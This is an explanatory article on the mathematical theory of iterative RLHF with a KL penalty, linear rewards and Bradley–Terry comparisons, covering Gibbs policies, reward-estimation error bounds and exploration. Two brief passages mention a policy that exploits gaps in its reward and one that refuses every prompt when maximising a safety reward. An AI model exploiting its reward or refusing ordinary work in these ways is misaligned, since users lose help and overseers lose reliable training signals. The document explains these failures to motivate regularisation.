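# Theory of Iterative RLHF in Batches with a KL Penalty and Linear Rewards

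## The learning problem: comparisons, linear rewards and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. The model answers a prompt twice, and a person picks the better answer. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a function that gives each answer a score, and then train the language model to produce answers with higher scores. In iterative RLHF, they repeat this cycle, using the improved model to generate the answers for the next batch of comparisons.

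The mathematical theory of iterative RLHF concerns a simplified form of this loop, in which the reward is a linear function of known features, people choose according to a standard statistical model, and the language model is penalized for moving away from its starting point. Under these conditions, researchers can prove how many comparisons are enough to come close to the best policy, how many updates that takes, and whether the model needs to try unfamiliar answers deliberately. *Gibbs Sampling from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) set up the version of the problem that later work has built on.

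### One turn of the loop

A policy π(a|x) is the probability that the model gives response a to prompt x. The theory treats the whole response as a single action, which makes the problem a contextual bandit. The learner sees a context (the prompt), takes one action and receives feedback on it, and the action does not affect later prompts. Training starts from a reference policy π_0, usually the model after supervised training on example answers.

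In each turn of the loop, the developers draw m prompts from a fixed distribution. For each prompt they sample one response from a policy π¹ and another from a policy π², and ask a person which is better. Both policies stay fixed within a batch. The developers then add the m new comparisons to the earlier ones, refit the reward to all of them, and compute new policies from the refitted reward. After T batches they have used mT comparisons.

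Xiong and colleagues use the two policies for different purposes. The main policy π¹ is the current best guess, and the guarantees concern its quality. The second policy, which they call the enhancer, is chosen to make the comparisons informative, so it may be worse than π¹ without weakening the result.

This is the batch-online protocol, which falls between fully sequential and offline learning. With m = 1, the learner refits after every comparison, so the process is fully sequential. This simplifies proofs but is impractical for a large model, where each refit means a training run. Offline learning uses a fixed dataset and no new human labels. Xiong and colleagues also count training against a frozen reward model as offline, even though the model generates new responses, because no person judges them.

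Hybrid learning combines an initial offline dataset with new batches and most closely matches industrial practice. According to Xiong and colleagues, Llama 2's developers started with about 1.5 million open-source comparisons, kept them in the training mix throughout, and collected about 1.4 million more during training. The developers of Llama 2 and Claude typically repeated the loop about once a week.

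### Comparisons and rewards

The link between rewards and human choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every response has a true reward r*(x,a), which nobody observes, and that a person shown two responses a and a′ to the same prompt prefers a with probability

P(a preferred to a′) = σ(r*(x,a) − r*(x,a′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the sigmoid, so two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the better response a 73.1% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it about 95%. In this model, people therefore sometimes choose the worse response, and they do so more often when the two are close in quality.

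The second assumption gives the reward a shape. Each prompt and response has a vector of d known features φ(x,a), of length at most 1, and the reward is

r(x,a) = ⟨θ, φ(x,a)⟩

for an unknown vector θ of norm at most B. In a language model the natural candidate for φ is the internal representation just before the final layer, as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, point out. Fitting the reward then amounts to fitting one last linear layer. The benefit of linearity is that the learner has only d numbers to find, however many responses there are, and a comparison between two responses carries information about others with related features.

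Under both assumptions, the probability that a beats a′ is σ(⟨θ, φ(x,a) − φ(x,a′)⟩). This is logistic regression, with the difference of the two feature vectors as the input and the person's choice as the outcome. The usual estimator is maximum likelihood, which picks the θ that makes the recorded choices most probable. A pair of responses with identical features gives no information about θ.

### The regularised objective

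Xiong and colleagues argue that a policy that always gives the highest-reward response is the wrong target for a generative model. Developers want varied outputs, and a policy that maximises reward alone is typically deterministic. It also exploits whatever the reward leaves out. In their example, a policy that maximises a safety reward tends to refuse every prompt.

The standard remedy is to charge the policy for its distance from π_0. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a given prompt is the average of log(π(a|x)/π_0(a|x)) over responses a drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π concentrates on responses that π_0 rarely gives. The regularised objective is

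J(π) = E[r*(x,a)] − β · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_0(·|x))],

where the expectations run over prompts and over the responses of π. The KL weight β > 0 sets the price of distance: a small β means weak regularisation. Notation differs between papers, and this matters for reading their bounds. Xiong and colleagues write η for this weight, while Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, write η for its inverse, 1/β.

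For any reward r, whether true or estimated, the policy that maximises the regularised objective has a closed form. Fix a prompt x and define

π_r(a|x) = π_0(a|x) · exp(r(x,a)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) = Σ_a π_0(a|x) · exp(r(x,a)/β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,a) = β log(π_r(a|x)/π_0(a|x)) + β log Z(x).

Now put this expression into the objective for an arbitrary policy π. The terms in log π_0 cancel, and what remains is

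E_π[r(x,a)] − β KL(π ‖ π_0) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π = π_r. So π_r is the unique maximiser, and the maximum value is β log Z(x). Statisticians call a distribution of this form a Gibbs distribution, which explains the name "Gibbs policy" and the original title of the paper by Xiong and colleagues. The optimal policy π* is the Gibbs policy of the true reward r*.

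The same identity gives the cost of using any other policy. With r = r*, it becomes

J(π*) − J(π) = β · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x))].

The left side is the suboptimality gap, the quantity that the theorems bound. Its sum over all rounds is the regret.

### A worked example

A simple example has one prompt with two possible responses, true rewards 1 and 0, and a reference policy that gives each response with probability 1/2. By the Gibbs formula, the optimal policy gives the better response with probability e^(1/β)/(e^(1/β) + 1) = σ(1/β). For several values of β, the table shows this probability and the objective for the reference policy, the optimal policy, and the deterministic policy that always gives the better response.

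| β | Probability of the better response under π* | J(π_0) | J(π*) | J of the deterministic policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.620 | 0.307 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.717 | 0.653 |
| 0.1 | more than 0.9999 | 0.500 | 0.931 | 0.931 |

At β = 1, the optimal policy still gives the worse response more than a quarter of the time. A policy that always gives the better response scores lower than the unchanged model, because its KL penalty of log 2 ≈ 0.693 exceeds its 0.5 gain in reward. At β = 0.1, the penalty is a tenth as large, and the optimal and deterministic policies differ in value by less than 0.00001. Xiong and colleagues use β = 0.1 in their experiments, so for reward differences of this size, the practical case is closer to the bottom row of the table.

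The optimal policy, called the Gibbs policy, depends on both β and the reference policy π_0. For any two responses, the odds under the Gibbs policy equal the odds under π_0 multiplied by exp(reward difference/β). Suppose there are only two responses, their rewards differ by 1, and π_0 gives the better one once in a thousand answers. The Gibbs policy raises this probability to about 0.27% at β = 1 and about 96% at β = 0.1.

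### Only differences on the same prompt count

Adding any amount c(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged, because c(x) cancels in the difference between two rewards, so no number of comparisons can reveal c(x). *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) likewise notes that in RLHF the learner can neither observe nor estimate absolute reward values.

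The learner does not need c(x), because adding it to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In the Gibbs policy, the factor exp(c(x)/β) appears in both the numerator and Z(x), so it cancels. The objective J rises by the average of c(x) for every policy, so suboptimality gaps do not change.

In the linear model, θ is ambiguous along any direction in which all responses to the same prompt have equal features. Zhu and colleagues pick a single representative by requiring the entries of θ to sum to zero. Another option is to subtract the average features of a reference policy, so that this policy has reward zero by convention.

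By contrast, the comparisons do determine the scale of the reward. Doubling all rewards would change a 73.1% preference into an 88.1% one, which would be detectable in the data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 1 corresponds to log-odds of 1 that a person prefers the higher-reward response, and β is measured in this unit of reward.

### Why a fixed dataset can fail

In offline learning, developers fit the reward to responses from one policy, often π_0, and then apply it to responses from another. Optimisation moves the new policy towards responses with high estimated reward, but some of these estimates are high only because the data covers those responses poorly.

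An example shows how much damage one such error can do. Suppose all responses to a prompt have true reward 0, so that π* is simply π_0. One of them has probability 1 in 10,000 under π_0 and a feature that the others lack. A thousand comparisons between responses from π_0 will most likely never include it, so nothing in the data rules out an estimated reward of 1. At β = 0.1, the Gibbs policy of this estimate multiplies the odds of the rare response by e^10, about 22,000, and produces it 69% of the time. The suboptimality gap is 0.57, more than half the reward range if rewards lie between 0 and 1. At β = 1, the same error would raise the probability to only 2.7 in 10,000, so a strong KL penalty protects against gaps in the data much better than a weak one.

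Zhu and colleagues proved a general result of this kind without a KL penalty. They constructed problems in which the policy that picks the response with the highest maximum-likelihood reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward for every dataset size n > 1, so more data of the same kind does not help. On the same problems, a pessimistic method, which marks down responses that the data cover poorly, has an error that shrinks like √(d/n), up to a term for the confidence level. The result is a worst case for a policy that puts all its weight on the top-scoring response, but the calculation above shows that a Gibbs policy with small β is close to such a policy.

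The pattern also appears in practice. Zhu and colleagues cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation against a learned reward continued. Xiong and colleagues quote a KL divergence of more than 25 between a trained model and its starting checkpoint. In natural logarithms, that means a typical response from the trained model is about 70 billion times as likely under that model as under the starting one, so no realistic dataset from the starting model would contain many such responses.

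Even unlimited offline data may not be enough to learn the optimal policy π*. Xiong and colleagues consider direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model, and let the size of the offline dataset go to infinity. The comparisons then determine the policy on responses that the data-collecting policy can produce, and leave it arbitrary on all others. A linear reward reduces this problem, because what the learner finds out about responses in the data carries over to other responses with related features. Learning still fails if the data never vary some feature that matters to π*. Coverage is the requirement that the data measure the feature directions, or include the responses, that π* depends on.

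Fresh batches address the problem by collecting comparisons on the responses the policy now produces. In the example, the developers could compare responses from the new policy with responses from π_0. The overrated response would appear in about 690 of the next 1,000 pairs and win only half of them, so the refitted reward would drop back towards zero. A new batch is less likely to correct an underestimate. If the estimate for a good but rare response is too low, the new policy will hardly ever produce it, and the next batch will contain little evidence of the mistake. This is why the second policy should be chosen with care.

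### Where the formulation comes from

The theory grew out of work on dueling bandits. *The K-Armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) studied a learner that must find the best of K options from noisy pairwise comparisons alone. Its main example was a search engine choosing between ranking methods. Users cannot put a number on the quality of a list of results, but their clicks on a mixture of two lists show which they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model was one of the paper's two examples of comparison probabilities that satisfied its assumptions. The options had no features, so the learner had to compare each of them separately.

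Dudík and colleagues added context to the problem in 2015, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024). Saha and Gopalan (2020) studied the linear version relevant here in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*. Each option has a d-dimensional feature vector and a linear score, and its chance of winning is the sigmoid of its score minus the other option's. They observed that, with feature differences as inputs, such comparisons are a special case of generalised linear bandits, which have known estimation tools. One of their algorithms keeps a set of promising options and compares the pair whose difference is most uncertain. Its regret grows like d√T over T comparisons, and they proved that no algorithm can do better than order √(dT).

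Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, moved from comparing options to comparing policies. In each round the learner chooses two policies, runs both, and observes which trajectory a person prefers. The preference model is again a sigmoid of a linear score. Regret is based on the average score of the two policies, so an exploratory second policy increases regret if it scores lower. Zhu and colleagues then studied the offline problem with language models in mind. Neither paper includes a KL penalty in the objective.

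Xiong and colleagues brought the KL penalty into the objective and combined it with batches, offline data and the unequal pair of policies. Zhao and colleagues credit them with the first provably efficient algorithm for RLHF in this form. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2024) published the final version of the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning under a new title, *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) and *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) still analyse the KL-regularised objective with Bradley–Terry comparisons. Zhao and colleagues keep the objective but let the learner observe noisy absolute rewards, because in recent work on reasoning models a program can often mark an answer as right or wrong.

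### What the model idealises

The theory assumes fixed, known features, which real reward models do not have. Zhu and colleagues note that in InstructGPT, the OpenAI system they use as an example, the features can change during reward training. A bound that depends on d, the number of features, therefore has no direct interpretation for a network that adjusts all its layers.

The analysis also assumes that the true reward is exactly linear in those features. If it is not, some error remains no matter how many comparisons the developers collect. Xiong and colleagues say they assume linearity for clarity, and they expect the analysis to extend to richer classes of reward functions, with other measures of complexity replacing d. The true reward would still have to lie in the chosen class. The Bradley–Terry model is also restrictive, because it implies that every person's choices come from one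 consistent scale. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* also covers a preference model that includes Bradley–Terry as a special case.

The last idealisation Xiong and colleagues make is a policy-improvement oracle, a procedure that takes any reward and returns its exact Gibbs policy. The formula for that policy includes a normalising constant, Z(x), which is a sum over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. Developers therefore approximate the policy by further training, often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that Xiong and colleagues describe as unstable and sensitive to implementation details. Because the theorems assume the oracle, they count the human comparisons a learner needs but leave out the computing time and errors of that training.

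## Refitting the reward after each batch, and what its errors cost

The theory assumes an exact policy-improvement oracle, so value is lost only through error in the estimated reward. The analysis first bounds how far the estimated θ can be from the true θ after a given set of comparisons, then converts that error into a loss in the value J. Halving the suboptimality gap takes four times as many comparisons under the older of two methods for this conversion, but only twice as many under the newer one.

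### The likelihood

Let z_i = φ(x_i,a_i) − φ(x_i,a_i′) be the feature difference in comparison i, and let y_i be 1 if the person preferred a_i and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood ℓ(θ) is the sum, over all n comparisons collected so far, of

y_i log σ(⟨θ, z_i⟩) + (1 − y_i) log σ(−⟨θ, z_i⟩).

Xiong and colleagues maximise it over all θ of norm at most B. The function is concave, so it has no misleading local maxima. Its gradient is the sum of (y_i − σ(⟨θ, z_i⟩)) z_i, in which each comparison contributes the gap between the recorded choice and the predicted probability. Its curvature comes from the slope of the sigmoid,

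σ′(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) = 1/(2 + e^u + e^(−u)).

A steeper sigmoid at the reward differences in the data gives the likelihood a sharper peak, which makes the estimate of θ more precise.

Annotators sometimes rank K responses at once. InstructGPT's developers split each ranking into K(K−1)/2 pairs and fitted the reward by maximizing the pairwise likelihood. Zhu and colleagues proved that this estimator's error is of the same order as that of maximum likelihood on the full rankings, but its asymptotic variance is larger, so splitting loses some of the labels' information.

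### The error bound

The covariance matrix records which directions of θ the comparisons have measured:

Σ = λI + z_1 z_1ᵀ + … + z_n z_nᵀ, with λ > 0.

It defines a norm, ‖v‖_Σ = √(vᵀΣv). For the estimation error θ̂ − θ*, where θ* is the true parameter, the squared Σ-norm equals λ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² plus the sum of the squared errors ⟨θ̂ − θ*, z_i⟩² in the reward differences of all past comparisons. The standard result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

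‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ))/γ² + λB²),

where C is an unspecified constant and γ is a lower bound on the slope of the sigmoid. The right side is the confidence radius ρ. It does not grow with n, although the left side adds up errors over n comparisons. The average squared error per comparison therefore falls at least as fast as ρ²/n.

The proof is short. Because θ̂ maximises the likelihood, ℓ(θ̂) ≥ ℓ(θ*). Because the slope is at least γ, ℓ(θ̂) is also at most

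ℓ(θ*) + ⟨∇ℓ(θ*), θ̂ − θ*⟩ − (γ/2) · (sum of ⟨θ̂ − θ*, z_i⟩²).

Together these give (γ/2) · (sum of squared errors) ≤ ⟨∇ℓ(θ*), θ̂ − θ*⟩. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the right side by ‖∇ℓ(θ*)‖_(Σ⁻¹) · ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ. The gradient at the true parameter has mean zero because people's choices match the predicted probabilities on average. For a fixed set of pairs, its expected squared Σ⁻¹-norm is at most d/4. Adding the λ term and solving for ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ gives the bound.

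The dimension d is the number of directions in which noise can push the estimate. It is also the size of the reward model, which can be much smaller than the language model. Xiong and colleagues point to evidence that even a compact model such as BERT can judge simple qualities like sentiment accurately. The term log(1/δ), which is added to d, grows slowly as the required confidence rises. Lowering δ from 5% to 0.5% increases it by only 2.3. The factor 1/γ² comes from converting errors in probabilities into errors in rewards.

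The term λB² arises from making Σ invertible when the data do not cover some direction. The constant λ appears in the analysis, not in the likelihood. Xiong and colleagues take λ to be at least of order d log(T/δ)/(γ²B²) for their sequential online result, and at that order λB² is similar in size to the noise term.

In the iterative loop, the responses in later batches depend on people's choices in earlier ones, so the comparisons are not independent. Martingale versions of the argument handle this dependence but add logarithmic factors. The radius in the same sequential result is of order √(d log(T/δ))/γ.

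### The curvature constant

The sigmoid flattens quickly as the reward difference grows. For each difference in the first column, the table gives the sigmoid's slope and the chance that the worse response wins. It also gives the factor 1/γ² that results if that difference is the largest possible.

| Largest reward difference | Slope of the sigmoid | Worse response wins | 1/γ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 50% | 16 |
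| 1 | 0.197 | 26.9% | 26 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 11.9% | 91 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.67% | about 22,600 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.0045% | about 485 million |

For large reward differences, the slope is close to e^(−difference), which is why the bound depends exponentially on the reward range. Large differences are hard to estimate because the higher-reward response nearly always wins. The lower-reward response wins about once in 150 comparisons when the difference is 5 and about once in 400 when it is 6, so distinguishing a difference of 5 from one of 6 takes hundreds of labels.

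The exact formula for γ depends on how the features are scaled. Xiong and colleagues assume that feature vectors have length at most 1 and θ has length at most B, and they set γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)), the slope at a reward difference of B. But two feature vectors of length 1 can point in opposite directions, so their difference can have length 2 and the reward difference can reach 2B, where the slope is smaller than the stated γ. Xiong and colleagues also assume true rewards between 0 and 1, but this does not fix the problem, because the estimate can lie anywhere in the ball of radius B and the proof depends on the slope at every point between the true θ and the estimate.

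The formula is valid if feature *differences* have length at most 1, which holds, for example, if every feature vector has length at most 1/2. Otherwise 2B must replace B. At B = 1, this change lowers γ from 0.197 to 0.105 and multiplies the required comparisons by 3.5. At B = 5, it multiplies them by about 21,000. The dependence on d and on the target accuracy stays the same. From here on, feature differences have length at most 1.

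Even with the right constant, 1/γ² is pessimistic. The proof combines the largest possible noise with the smallest possible slope, but no single pair has both, because the variance of a binary choice equals the slope of the sigmoid at that pair. A pair with a predictable winner therefore carries little information but also adds little noise. *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) builds this equality into its confidence set, which is much smaller than the older, ellipsoidal one. It traces the factor 1/γ in the older set to the use of one global bound on the slope. *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model* (2020) removes the direct dependence on 1/γ from the confidence width, provided the dataset exceeds a minimum size.

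The exponential factor can reappear in the length of an initial exploration phase. The algorithm in *Enjoying Non-linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (2025) starts with such a phase, which narrows the candidate parameters until their predictions differ by at most 1. The analysis has no exponential constant after that, but the phase's length is proportional to the paper's counterpart of 1/γ.

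RLHF theorists have mostly accepted the e^B factor. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* has it in its sample sizes for preference data, attributes it to the non-linearity of the preference model, and notes that it is common in this literature. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) tries to remove it by choosing which comparisons to collect. According to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a line of work avoids the exponential factor by bounding preference regret instead of reward regret. Preference regret is a different measure, because a large loss in reward changes the preference probability very little where the sigmoid is flat.

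### Refitting on all batches or only the newest

The loop pools all comparisons collected so far. Xiong and colleagues did the same in their experiments, training the last of three rounds of DPO on the data from all three. Each round restarted training from the initial model rather than the previous round's. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, analyses the same scheme, with a growing dataset and a fixed reference policy.

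Old comparisons remain valid because a person's choice between two responses depends on the responses and θ*, not on the policy that wrote them. Each new comparison adds a term z zᵀ to Σ, so the uncertainty about any direction never increases. After t batches of equal size, the average error in reward differences is of order √(d/(mt))/γ, compared with √(d/m)/γ for a fit to the newest batch alone.

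Fitting the reward to only the newest batch can also lose information from earlier batches. Suppose the features are politeness and accuracy, and early batches teach the model to be polite. Responses in the next batch are then all about equally polite, so comparisons between them contain almost no information about how much people value politeness. This fit could give politeness any weight, including a negative one, and the next policy would be optimized for the resulting reward.

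Pooling takes more computation. Over ten batches of m comparisons, with a single pass per refit, a learner that refits to all the data so far processes 55m comparisons, while one that uses only new data processes 10m. Pooling also relies on the model being right. If people's preferences drift, or the reward is not exactly linear, old comparisons pull the fit towards responses the policy no longer produces, and recent data may deserve more weight.

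*Jointly Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2022) gives a compromise. Its update minimises the loss on the newest observation plus a penalty

‖θ − θ_old‖²_W / (2 + D),

where θ_old is the previous estimate, W accumulates the outer products of past features weighted by the slope of the sigmoid, and D bounds how far the predictions of the candidate parameters can differ. The penalty holds θ in place along well-measured directions and lets it move along the others. The learner stores one vector and one d × d matrix instead of the whole history.

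### Which directions remain uncertain

The error bound covers past comparisons in total, but the policy needs reward differences for new pairs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error for a new feature difference z is at most

|⟨θ̂ − θ*, z⟩| ≤ ρ · ‖z‖_(Σ⁻¹).

The factor ‖z‖_(Σ⁻¹) is the uncertainty of z. Xiong and colleagues explain it as a bound on the ratio of the error on the new pair to the total error on the data already seen. It depends only on which pairs people have compared, not on their answers, so a learner can compute how informative a pair would be before anyone labels it.

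This example again uses politeness and accuracy, with λ = 1. The two responses in each comparison differ by one unit in a single feature. The table shows the uncertainty for three new pairs, each with a feature difference of length 1. One pair differs only in politeness, one only in accuracy, and one equally in both.

| Comparisons so far | Politeness | Accuracy | Both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
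| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 on politeness | 0.100 | 1 | 0.711 |
| 10,000 on politeness | 0.010 | 1 | 0.707 |
| 50 on each | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.140 |

In the second row Σ is the diagonal matrix with entries 101 and 1, so the uncertainty is 1/√101 for politeness and still 1 for accuracy. Another 9,900 labels on politeness would not reduce the uncertainty for accuracy and would barely reduce it for mixed pairs. Splitting 100 labels evenly between politeness and accuracy gives a useful estimate in every direction.

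The elliptical potential lemma limits how often a learner can meet an uncertain pair. When a comparison adds z zᵀ to Σ, the determinant of Σ grows by the factor 1 + ‖z‖²_(Σ⁻¹), so uncertain comparisons enlarge it the most. But the determinant cannot grow fast, since the trace of Σ rises by at most 1 per comparison and, for a given trace, the determinant is largest when all eigenvalues are equal. Taking logarithms and adding up over n comparisons gives

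sum of min(1, ‖z_i‖²_(Σ⁻¹)) ≤ 2d log(1 + n/(dλ)),

where each term uses the matrix Σ as it stood before comparison i. With d = 10, λ = 1 and n = 10,000, the right side is about 138, so the average squared uncertainty over the run is at most 0.014. Xiong and colleagues also quote a version that limits the number of surprises regardless of n. With the same d and λ, at most 228 comparisons can ever have an uncertainty above 0.5. For rewards that are not linear, the eluder dimension plays the role that d plays here.

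Batching complicates this because the learner does not update Σ within a batch and may measure the same uncertain direction m times. Xiong and colleagues divide the sum of outer products by m, so that each batch counts as one averaged comparison and the lemma applies to the number of batches.

The lemma covers only pairs that people compare. In the politeness example, it holds even though accuracy stays unknown. A policy's loss depends on how its responses differ from those of π*, but the learner cannot sample from π*. The enhancer is meant to add such differences to the data.

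### From reward error to policy loss: the linear route

Let r̂ be the estimated reward, π̂ its Gibbs policy, and φ(x,π) the average feature vector of the responses that π gives to prompt x. Also let Ĵ be the regularised objective with r̂ in place of r*. Then J(π) equals Ĵ(π) plus the average of r* − r̂ under π. Since π̂ maximises Ĵ, the Gibbs identity from the previous section gives Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂) = −β E[KL(π*‖π̂)]. Subtracting J(π̂) from J(π*) yields

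J(π*) − J(π̂) = E[⟨θ̂ − θ*, φ(x,π̂) − φ(x,π*)⟩] − β E[KL(π*‖π̂)].

This decomposition comes from Xiong and colleagues. Some of their theorems print the KL divergence with its arguments reversed, but the derivation gives the order used here. The inner product is positive when r̂ overestimates the reward of π̂'s responses relative to those of π*. The inner product is at most ρ times the average uncertainty of φ(x,π̂) − φ(x,π*), so a bound on θ̂ − θ* gives a bound on the loss.

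Xiong and colleagues keep the negative KL term in their theorems but do not use it to improve the rate. The remaining term is linear in the error of θ̂, which falls like 1/√n. Reaching a gap of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons, the same as without a KL penalty.

### The quadratic route

The other derivation starts from the exact identity of the previous section,

J(π*) − J(π̂) = β E[KL(π̂‖π*)].

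Kang derives the same identity for greedy RLHF, where the learner samples from π̂ without an exploration bonus. When π̂ is close to π*, this divergence scales roughly with the square of the difference between them.

To make this precise, let Δ(x,a) = r̂(x,a) − r*(x,a) be the reward error, and let π_s be the Gibbs policy of r* + sΔ, so that π_s moves from π* to π̂ as s goes from 0 to 1. As s grows, π_s shifts probability towards responses with above-average Δ, at a rate proportional to 1/β. Differentiating β KL(π_s‖π*) with respect to s gives (s/β) times the variance of Δ under π_s. The loss at prompt x is therefore

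(1/β) · ∫₀¹ s · Var_(π_s)[Δ(x,a)] ds,

which is at most 1/(2β) times the largest of these variances. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* proves a bound of this kind, namely 1/β times the average of Δ² under one of the intermediate policies, and uses it to improve the rate. (The paper writes η for 1/β.) The variance form has the further advantage that adding the same error to every response to a prompt costs nothing, as it should, because comparisons cannot reveal such an error.

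The two-response example from the previous section shows the squaring. With β = 1 and a true reward difference of 1, π* gives the better response with probability 0.731. Suppose the learner overestimates that difference.

| Estimated difference | Better response under π̂ | Inner-product term | β·KL(π*‖π̂) | Loss J(π*) − J(π̂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.750 | 0.0019 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 1.2 | 0.769 | 0.0075 | 0.0038 | 0.0037 |
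| 1.4 | 0.802 | 0.0284 | 0.0147 | 0.0137 |

Doubling the error from 0.2 to 0.4 multiplies the loss by 3.7, close to the factor of four that a quadratic would give.

The table also shows why the linear route overstates the loss. Together, the two exact expressions for the loss imply that the inner-product term equals β times the sum of the two KL divergences, so it is quadratic in the reward error when that error is small. At an estimate of 1.2, the term is the reward error of 0.2 multiplied by a shift in probability of only 0.037. The usual argument bounds the shift by the uncertainty of the feature difference, which does not account for the fact that a small reward error moves the policy only slightly. If the shift could be as large as 1, the bound on the loss would be 0.2, over 50 times the true value.

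### From 1/ε² to 1/ε

With good coverage, the average squared reward error after n comparisons is of order d/(γ²n), ignoring logarithms. The linear route takes the square root and bounds the gap by about √(d/n)/γ, so reaching a gap of ε takes about d/(γ²ε²) comparisons. The quadratic route uses the squared error directly and bounds the gap by about d/(βγ²n), so reaching ε takes about d/(βγ²ε) comparisons. The linear route therefore needs about β/ε times as many. For a gap of 0.01, that is 100 times as many at β = 1 and 10 times as many at β = 0.1. For a gap of 0.1 at β = 0.1, the two routes need about the same number.

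The loss is quadratic in the reward error only while the error is small compared with β. Suppose β = 0.1 and the learner overrates one of two equally good responses. An error of 0.02 gives a loss of 0.0005, and doubling the error to 0.04 gives a loss of 0.0020, four times as much. An error of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.033, but doubling it to 0.4 gives a loss of 0.060, less than twice as much. Once the error exceeds β, the policy already gives the overrated response most of the time, so a further increase in the error can move little more probability to it.

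The same two regimes appear in problems with many steps. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that knows the rewards but must learn from samples how its actions change the state. Liu proved that, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the problem's size and horizon, the number of samples needed scales as 1/(ε · max(ε, β)), which is 1/ε² for ε above β and 1/(βε) below it. Over a wide range of ε, no algorithm can do better. In simulations on a small problem with N samples, the loss fell first like 1/√N and later like 1/N. These results support the quadratic mechanism, but because the setting has no human comparisons, they do not establish the size of the constants in RLHF.

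The loss from a reward error also depends on how developers use the reward. Kang measures the loss from always giving the response that the estimated reward ranks highest. By this measure, the estimates of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4 in the table all have zero loss, because each ranks the better response first. Kang proves that this loss falls exponentially with the number of offline comparisons if the best response leads every alternative by a fixed margin for every reward in a compact class. The number of comparisons needed to reach a loss of ε then grows as log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε, and developers have a reliable ranking well before the Gibbs policy's probabilities are accurate.

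The quadratic bound averages squared reward errors over policies between π* and π̂, but the likelihood controls those errors only on pairs that people have compared, so the data must cover the responses these policies produce. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* first estimates the reward with an error of at most β for every response. The Gibbs policy for this estimate gives every response at least e^(−4), or about 1/55, of its probability under any of the intermediate policies, so sampling from it covers them all. The paper's two-stage algorithm obtains the first estimate from comparisons between responses of π_0, which works only if π_0 has good coverage.

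## Choosing a second policy that explores

Xiong and colleagues choose the second policy, the enhancer, based on how much comparing it with the first policy would reveal about the reward, so they do not need π_0 to have good coverage. The algorithm can start without any data and reaches a suboptimality gap of ε after about d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### One round of the algorithm

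Xiong and colleagues call the algorithm Online Iterative GSHF, for Gibbs Sampling from Human Feedback. It has two options for the second policy. Option I uses a fixed policy such as π_0 and relies on offline data with good coverage. Option II constructs the enhancer. Round t of Option II has five steps:

1. Fit θ_t by maximum likelihood to all comparisons so far.
2. Compute the main policy π_t¹, the Gibbs policy of the estimated reward ⟨θ_t, φ⟩.
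3. For each candidate policy π′, compute its uncertainty relative to the main policy, U_t(π′), which is the average over prompts of ‖φ(x,π′) − φ(x,π_t¹)‖_(Σ_t⁻¹).
4. Keep the candidates that satisfy β · E[KL(π′‖π_t¹)] ≤ ρ · U_t(π′). Among these, choose the one with the largest U_t as the enhancer π_t².
5. Draw m prompts, sample one response to each from π_t¹ and one from π_t², and ask a person which is better.

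After T rounds, the algorithm outputs one of the T main policies.

Since Σ_t counts each past batch as one averaged comparison, the confidence radius is

ρ = C · √((d + log(T/δ))/(γ²m) + λB²),

and it shrinks as the batches grow. The candidates in step 3 are the Gibbs policies of all parameter vectors of norm at most B, so the search runs over d numbers. It is still a hard optimisation problem, because the learner maximises a norm, and the theory leaves out its computing cost.

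Step 4 limits how far the enhancer can move from the main policy. The left side is the penalty for moving, and the right side is the largest error in the estimated reward that the move could reveal. In their pseudocode, Xiong and colleagues compare an average KL divergence with a sum of m uncertainties, but the lemma that supports this step has sums on both sides, which is equivalent to the rule above.

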